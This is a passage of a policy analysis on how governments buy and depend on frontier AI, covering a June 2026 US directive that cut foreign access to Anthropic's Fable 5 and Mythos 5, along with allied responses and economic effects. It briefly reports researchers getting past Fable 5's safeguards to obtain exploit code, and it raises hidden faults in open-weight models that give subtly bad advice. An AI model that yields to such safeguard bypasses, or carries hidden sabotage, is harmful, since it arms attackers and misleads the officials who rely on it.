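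- let more agencies use flexible contracts like the Pentagon's;
- give a permanent legal basis to CAISI, which an administration could otherwise reshape or close.

Despite their different politics, both think tanks want Congress to pay for experts and secure computing, and want the government to be able to evaluate models itself. Mahmood's agenda is more practical about how to recruit the experts. Nguyen and Horowitz pay more attention to who should set the legal limits on the government's use of AI, and to whether officials will respect those limits.

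Both the reserve that Mahmood proposes and the one in NSPM-11 would need strict rules on conflicts of interest. An engineer who works for OpenAI most of the year should not choose between ChatGPT and Gemini for the Pentagon while serving in the reserve. But the same engineer could be very useful in an emergency, for example if an AI agent had damaged a military network and nobody in government understood why.

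### Jobs, investment and economic policy

General indices of AI readiness measure little of this. The International Monetary Fund's 2024 AI Preparedness Index scores 174 economies on digital infrastructure, workers' skills and labour policies, innovation, and regulation. The United States ranks near the top. The index is a reasonable measure of whether an economy can benefit from AI, but a country can score well because of its universities and internet connections even if its intelligence agencies cannot run the newest version of ChatGPT. It also does not measure how well a government would respond if AI put many people out of work within a year or two.

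Office work may already show some sign of this. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to Axios' *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers point to AI as a possible cause. It is unlikely to be the only one, because the fall began when AI agents could do very little office work. The size of the gap also depends on how well the old trend would have held.

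The researchers attribute the gap to employers not hiring people rather than to layoffs, and American policy is badly suited to that problem. The Labor Department and the states run unemployment insurance, which mainly supports people who have lost a job, so a graduate who cannot find a first job usually gets nothing. The Federal Reserve can cut interest rates to encourage hiring, but lower rates will help less if companies would rather buy more AI. Only Congress has the power to pay for training or widen unemployment support on a large scale.

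The economist Jason Furman estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres has so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom. The effect is small partly because much of the money is spent on imports. An end to the boom would therefore do limited direct damage to the economy. Financial losses could be larger, since five technology companies have committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026).

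The Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators chaired by the Treasury secretary, is responsible for watching for that kind of danger. But it is concerned with the financial system, not with whether the Pentagon's suppliers survive. If a slump threatened a company whose model the NSA relied on, the Treasury, the Pentagon and Congress would all have a say in any rescue, and it is unclear which of them would prepare one.

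### Is the government too slow or too fast?

Vaintrob gives three reasons slow adoption is dangerous. A government that cannot use AI may be too slow to handle crises that AI causes. It may also lose the ability to oversee companies that use AI far better than it does. And if agencies put off adoption, a crisis may later force them to adopt powerful systems with little time for testing and few staff who understand them.

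The third reason is the most convincing, because it applies even if AI in government is risky. Staff who have spent two years finding a chatbot's mistakes in memos are better prepared to supervise an agent than staff who start using chatbots and agents in the same month. Vaintrob also warns that hasty adoption could let outsiders manipulate government systems or cause catastrophic failures, and she proposes keeping emergency teams of experts ready in case the government adopts AI late and in a rush.

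A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that *The AI Adoption Gap* should say more about the downsides of making the government dependent on AI. The paper does mention that dependence could weaken oversight of AI companies. But the objection is stronger now than it was in 2025, because the Pentagon has since taken about seven months to remove one company's model.

There is also good evidence that the government has adopted AI faster than it has put controls in place. FedScoop reports that the inspector general at Veterans Affairs found the department had given clinical staff AI chat tools without proper oversight, which put patients at risk and limited its ability to monitor errors. Gallego fears that an accident with a hastily fielded military system could lead an ally to withdraw American access to its bases or airspace. An enemy that understood this would have a reason to cause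 such an accident.

Whether adopting AI too slowly or too quickly is the greater danger depends on the agency. Slow adoption handicapped the CIA's analysts, who in May 2026 could not use a version of ChatGPT that any member of the public could buy. The Pentagon, by contrast, has given AI to millions of people and used it in a war, even though its auditors still find basic faults in the data and too few people to oversee testing.

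Vaintrob recommends that the government hire more experts, because the people who can spot a dangerous model can also approve a safe one quickly. The Pentagon made both tasks harder in 2025 when it cut the staff of its weapons-testing office.

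## Buyers outside the United States

American agencies that lost access to a model in 2026 could at least complain to their own government. A foreign government that uses an American model depends on both the company that makes it and the US government, which regulates the company, and it has little influence over either. For example, OpenAI took 83 days to report Australia's Medicare breach, and in June the US government cut off other allies' access to two models in a single evening.

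### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding and fixing software flaws.

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. It ordered the company to "suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national", according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios reported that the company would need a licence to export either model or transfer it within the country, and would face penalties if it disobeyed.

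Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, as it later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. An official told Axios that the administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, and that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences.

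Anthropic says that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that anyone can download. If that is right, the order denied allies a tool while attackers could still get the ability that had caused the alarm. The government's better argument is that somebody had found a gap in the safeguards almost immediately, and a wider gap might have given attackers Mythos's full hacking capabilities.

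The order's legal basis was also doubtful. Export specialists told Reuters that customers use these models remotely and the company does not ship them abroad (The Next Web, *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*). Legion, a legal start-up, sued on 23 June because its developers in Canada had lost access (SC Magazine UK). The government lifted the controls a week later.

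### Who lost access and who got it back first

British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers had built Fable 5 into their work when the model stopped working without warning. The European Union had spent weeks negotiating for access to Mythos. Anthropic offered access in early June, but the EU lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

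The directive did not cover Anthropic's older models. According to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026), about 200 institutions in 15 countries had access to the earlier Mythos Preview. They could presumably keep using it.

US customers regained access to Mythos 5 before foreign customers did. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that on 26 June the government let Anthropic supply the model to a group of more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order. Glasswing's foreign members were still waiting for Mythos 5.

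As part of the settlement, Anthropic promised to give the US government earlier access to important new models, tell it about serious jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Foreign governments got no comparable promises. The Commerce Department can still withdraw access when it sees fit, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

Accounts differ on whether Britain sought an exemption from the ban. The Next Web, citing The Telegraph, says that Keir Starmer's government spent a weekend lobbying for one and that a source close to President Trump said there was "zero chance" of getting it. *US Export Controls Impact on UK Prime Minister's Advocacy* (Miller, 2026) says the British government denied that Starmer had sought one. Britain did not get an exemption. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said the ban had direct implications for defence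 because drones, counter-drone systems and cybersecurity now use the most capable models.

### Agreements with American companies

Britain had signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and with OpenAI that July. Such agreements cost little, and a government that buys from the leading companies gets the most capable models for as long as its access lasts. But the memoranda are not legally binding, and even a binding contract could not have obliged Anthropic to disobey the US government.

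A good contract could still require the supplier to give notice of a shutdown, where the law allows it, or to help the buyer move to another model. Some suppliers go a little further. RUSI notes that Microsoft has promised to go to court if any government orders it to stop its cloud operations in Europe. That is a serious commitment, but a court case could easily take longer than the Fable cut-off, which lasted only 19 days.

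A second American supplier helps a foreign buyer if the first fails or withdraws, but not if the US government restricts both. While the EU had no access to Mythos, it could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. But in the same month, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, reportedly because the US government asked it to.

Grimm proposes a stronger arrangement, modelled on Britain's Trident nuclear missiles. Britain controls its own nuclear weapons but relies on the United States to maintain them. In the same way, a European government could run American models in its own data centres, cut off from the internet, and receive updates a few weeks after each release.

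The Pentagon's copy of Claude kept working for months after the ban, which supports part of this idea. A European copy would also keep working after a cut-off, though it would slowly fall behind newer models. Getting one would be difficult, because Anthropic or OpenAI would have to place its most valuable property in foreign data centres, which spies could break into, and Washington would have to agree. An order like June's would also make it unlawful for the company to keep helping its foreign customer. Even so, a government that wants the best models and some protection from a sudden cut-off is unlikely to find a better arrangement.

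### Access through an AI security institute

Since the British government founded it in 2023, the AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested leading models before their release. For example, it helped test Fable 5's safeguards. This work gives British officials early warning of what a new model can do, but it requires specialist staff and computing power.

The companies take part in testing by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) voluntarily. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior official said this was "because they're American companies". Anthropic had already withheld its new Mythos 5.1 from the institute. The Straits Times, citing The Telegraph, reported that the administration reversed its request within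 about three weeks (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026).

Grimm thinks institutes like Britain's AISI are the best route to operational use of frontier models in Europe, because they already deal with the companies and employ people who understand the technology. He wants the institute Germany announced in June to copy AISI, which can pay more than most of the British government and can hire foreigners.

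That is good advice for a government that wants to judge models well. But a company that gives an institute access to a model for testing won't necessarily supply the same government's army, because the two kinds of access need different contracts, security approvals and permissions from Washington.

The EU has a firmer right to examine models because its AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them. RUSI prefers this published legal basis to the secret threshold in President Trump's June executive order. But companies are wary of the AI Office because it is also their regulator. Its powers are also limited to checking whether models comply with the law, so EU staff could not use these powers to get Mythos for cyber defence.

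### France and Mistral

In December 2025 France's armed forces ministry awarded Mistral AI, a French developer, a three-year framework agreement, according to Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making*. The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026) reports that Mistral's models, software and services are available to the armed forces and to public bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission and the navy's hydrographic service. The ministry's AI agency, AMIAD, oversees the agreement.

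*« Un véritable changement de paradigme »* (Thierry, 2026) lists drafting arms contracts, planning naval missions and controlling a robotic unit called Pendragon among the uses. For office work, the ministry has had its own platform, GenIAI, since late 2024. It runs on the ministry's secure network and has reached more than 100,000 users, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore.

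France's civilian government has also chosen French AI tools. On 16 June, four days after the American directive, it announced them for all its officials and barred those officials from using ChatGPT (Imperatrice (2026), in *ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires*). The government must have planned the change well before the cut-off, but the cut-off made the decision easier to defend.

France accepts weaker models in exchange for this control. Grimm reports that Mistral Medium 3.5 performs worse than GPT-5.4 nano, one of OpenAI's smallest models, and costs 14 times as much. The value of the military contract is not public, and the ministry may pay quite different prices, so outsiders cannot tell how much extra France spends. Mistral has since released a newer model, which customers can download and run themselves, according to Euronews' *Mistral publie son dernier modèle d'IA* (2026).

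As in the Pentagon, the gap matters much less for office work than for cyber defence. Some Europeans want to close it by requiring governments to buy European AI. Grimm argues that this would not raise enough money. If three large governments each spent $1 billion a year on Mistral, the total would equal 6% of Anthropic's annual revenue at the time he wrote, or about 4.4% of its more recent rate of about $68 billion a year.

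Britain has the same funding problem. Its Sovereign AI Fund has £500 million for domestic developers, less than Anthropic earns in a week. A group that includes the defence companies BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK plans to build what it calls Britain's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". With funding on that scale, British developers are more likely to produce a good specialised model than a rival to Mythos.

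France is also trying not to depend too heavily on any one domestic supplier. La Lettre's *Les armées durcissent les règles d'accès à leurs marchés* (2026) reports that the French procurement agency is rewriting its contract clauses to require open systems that can take in AI from start-ups and AMIAD. If this works, the forces could replace a model without replacing the radar or command system around it. Removing Claude from Maven would have been easier if the Pentagon had required open systems from the start.

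### Shared purchasing through NATO

In March 2025 NATO's communications agency bought a version of Maven from Palantir for the alliance's operational command. NATO said it completed the purchase six months after setting out the requirement, which is very fast for an organisation with 32 members. NATO did not publish the price.

When small countries buy together, they don't each have to choose, secure and test such a system alone, and allied staff see the same picture of a battle. They gain little independence, because the supplier is American and the United States is the alliance's most powerful member. The announcement said that the system uses large language models but didn't name their makers.

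An order worded like the June directive would be particularly awkward for NATO, because the directive forbade access by foreign nationals wherever they were, and most people at a NATO headquarters are foreign nationals under American law. If such an order covered a model inside NATO's Maven, an American officer could lawfully use it but a Dutch colleague could not. NATO could protect itself by negotiating a standing exemption for alliance systems before it builds plans around a particular model.

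### Open-weight models

A government can also download an open-weight model and run it on its own computers. The weights are usually free, but the government has to pay for chips, electricity and skilled staff. Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that running a model this way gives a state more control than any contract with a supplier.

He is right about control but overstates the performance of open models when he says they have reached the frontier. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and in January Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, put China about six months behind the United States, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). RUSI finds that the gap between open and closed models in hacking ability has narrowed sharply, but that closed models still do best at the hardest work. For many other jobs, a six-month-old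 model is good enough.

Singapore's national AI programme builds on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The programme is civilian, and a defence ministry would have to worry more about faults that Alibaba, or somebody who had infiltrated the company, might have hidden in the weights. Running Qwen on an isolated network stops it from sending secrets to China, but not from giving subtly bad advice, for example about a Chinese ship.

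Open-weight models also fall behind newer ones if nobody replaces them. Grimm says European Commission staff cannot use closed models on confidential material and get outdated versions of Meta's Llama instead. The Commission fully controls those models, but its staff would probably be better off with a newer model, even if the Commission had less control over it.

| Response | Example | Cost | Capability lost | Control gained |
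|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with American companies | Britain, Anthropic and OpenAI | Little for a memorandum; usual prices for use | None while access lasts | Very little |
| AI security institute | Britain's AISI | Specialist staff and computing | Access is for testing, not daily use | Early knowledge of new models |
| Domestic developer | France and Mistral | Contract value not public; poor value by Grimm's comparison | Small for office work, large for cyber operations | Supplier under French law; data on French networks |
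| Shared purchasing | NATO's Maven | Not public | Little while Washington agrees | Common software, still American |
| Open-weight model | Singapore and Qwen | Free weights; own chips and staff | About six months, by Hassabis's estimate | A copy that no supplier can withdraw |

A sensible government would combine these. It could use American models where a lead of a few months matters, and keep an open-weight or domestic model ready for work that must continue during a cut-off. It would need to test the backup model on that work beforehand, for the same reasons the Pentagon does.

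### Would European law have prevented the Anthropic dispute?

One plausible argument for European procurement law is that it would have kept the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic from taking the form it did. In an ordinary European tender, the buyer sets out the main terms before companies bid. If a ministry demanded "any lawful use" from the start, Anthropic could decline to bid, or the ministry could reject its offer. If the ministry wanted to change the terms substantially after signing, it would normally have to hold a new competition.

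The EU's 2009 directive on defence and security procurement also lets a rejected bidder ask for reasons and challenge the decision before an independent review body, though the ministry can withhold sensitive information. A ministry excludes a company from one contract at a time, and nothing in the directive would let a defence minister forbid all military suppliers from doing business with Anthropic, as Hegseth tried to do.

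The ministry could still exclude Anthropic fairly easily. Article 39 of the directive allows a buyer to reject a company that lacks "the reliability necessary to exclude risks to the security of the Member State", and the buyer may use evidence from secret sources. According to the directive's preamble, the risk may lie in features of the product. A ministry could argue that a model with contractual limits on military use has such a feature. The D.C. Circuit read the American statute in a similar way.

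The directive doesn't apply to contracts for intelligence activities, and Article 346 of the EU's main treaty lets member states depart from the usual rules to protect essential security interests. But the EU's Court of Justice checks such claims. In 2018 it ruled against Austria, which had awarded its passport printing to one company without a tender, because Austria had not shown that a less restrictive approach would fail.

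Governments can also ban a supplier under other laws, as Sweden did when it kept the Chinese company Huawei out of its 5G networks. Under European procurement law, the Anthropic dispute would probably have been a quieter one over a rejected bid, with the company learning the reasons for the decision earlier. The law would not have forced a ministry to accept Anthropic's limits. It also would not have helped any European customer in June, because the order came from the US government.

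### What China's armed forces buy

China has its own leading developers, so it does not share the allies' problem. American officials and analysts often say that it has also overcome the obstacles the Pentagon faces in using frontier models. Generous and colleagues, for example, contrast those obstacles with a "tight integration" between AI companies and the People's Liberation Army (PLA) in China, but they cite one source for this and do not test it.

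The PLA's published procurement notices are only partial evidence of who supplies its AI, but they show that it can buy from outside the traditional defence industry. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a CSET study, examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence groups and their research institutes were the leading suppliers, but most of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts were companies with no declared state ownership, many of them young.

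Those contracts covered all kinds of AI and predate the model that made the Chinese developer DeepSeek famous in January 2025. Reuters' *Robot dogs and AI drone swarms* (2025) is more informative about language models. It found a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Qwen.

A tender that asks for DeepSeek's model is weak evidence that DeepSeek works with the PLA. Anyone can download the model's weights for free, so a defence contractor or military university can build a system on them without telling the company. An unnamed American official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek was willingly helping China's military, and that its name appeared more than 150 times in the procurement records of the PLA and connected organisations. Those mentions could all refer to systems built on downloaded weights without the company's help.

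"Tight integration" therefore fairly describes the state-owned groups, but the public evidence on the leading model makers mostly shows that the PLA wants their products. Secret contracts could exist that show closer ties. Chinese law also requires companies to assist state intelligence work, so a developer there would be unlikely to keep limits like Anthropic's. Open weights already give the PLA a copy it can use as it likes without asking the developer, which the Pentagon had to negotiate for.

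### Alliances and bargaining

The US government wants its allies to use American AI, but its actions in June showed them the risk of doing so. In 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Asian ministers that "American AI is open for business" and that the United States was ready to make deals, according to Tech Policy Press' *Washington's Quest for AI Dominance*. The Commerce Department is now choosing groups of companies to sell complete AI packages abroad, from chips to applications, with government help on finance, export licences and diplomacy.

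*What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), by the Berlin think tank GPPi, warns that Washington could use these packages as leverage. For example, Washington might let a country have a restricted model only if the country also bought American chips and cloud services. A foreign developer could join a package as the main model supplier in its own country, so Mistral might sell to France as part of an American-led group. France would then keep a French model but depend on American companies for much of what the model runs on. GPPi also allows for a less calculated explanation, that different parts of the administration want different things and nobody has settled the programme's purpose.

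Allies have kept cooperating with the United States despite their complaints. In late June, while Washington was still restricting Anthropic's models, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of chips and minerals for AI. They had few better options. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that no other country is close enough in data centres or chip production to make the Trump administration reconsider. Europe has some leverage, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But using that leverage against the United States would also hurt Europe, whose AI companies need those chips.

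The loss of trust may take longer to appear. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, compares the cut-off with Edward Snowden's 2013 revelations about American surveillance, which came out while Kerry was acting commerce secretary. American technology companies then faced years of suspicion in Europe, and the EU's highest court twice struck down agreements on transferring data across the Atlantic. Kerry counts 46 countries that now put public money into their own AI projects. Many of those projects won't produce a competitive model, but they will still move some government contracts away from American suppliers.

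Unequal access also creates a military problem for the United States. Its allies hold American secrets, host American bases and connect their networks to American ones. If the NSA uses Mythos to repair its own systems while a close ally has to wait, a foreign intelligence service can look for the same secrets on the ally's computers. So an administration that wants to protect American systems first has good reason to keep the wait short and to tell allied cyber defenders in advance when they will get access.
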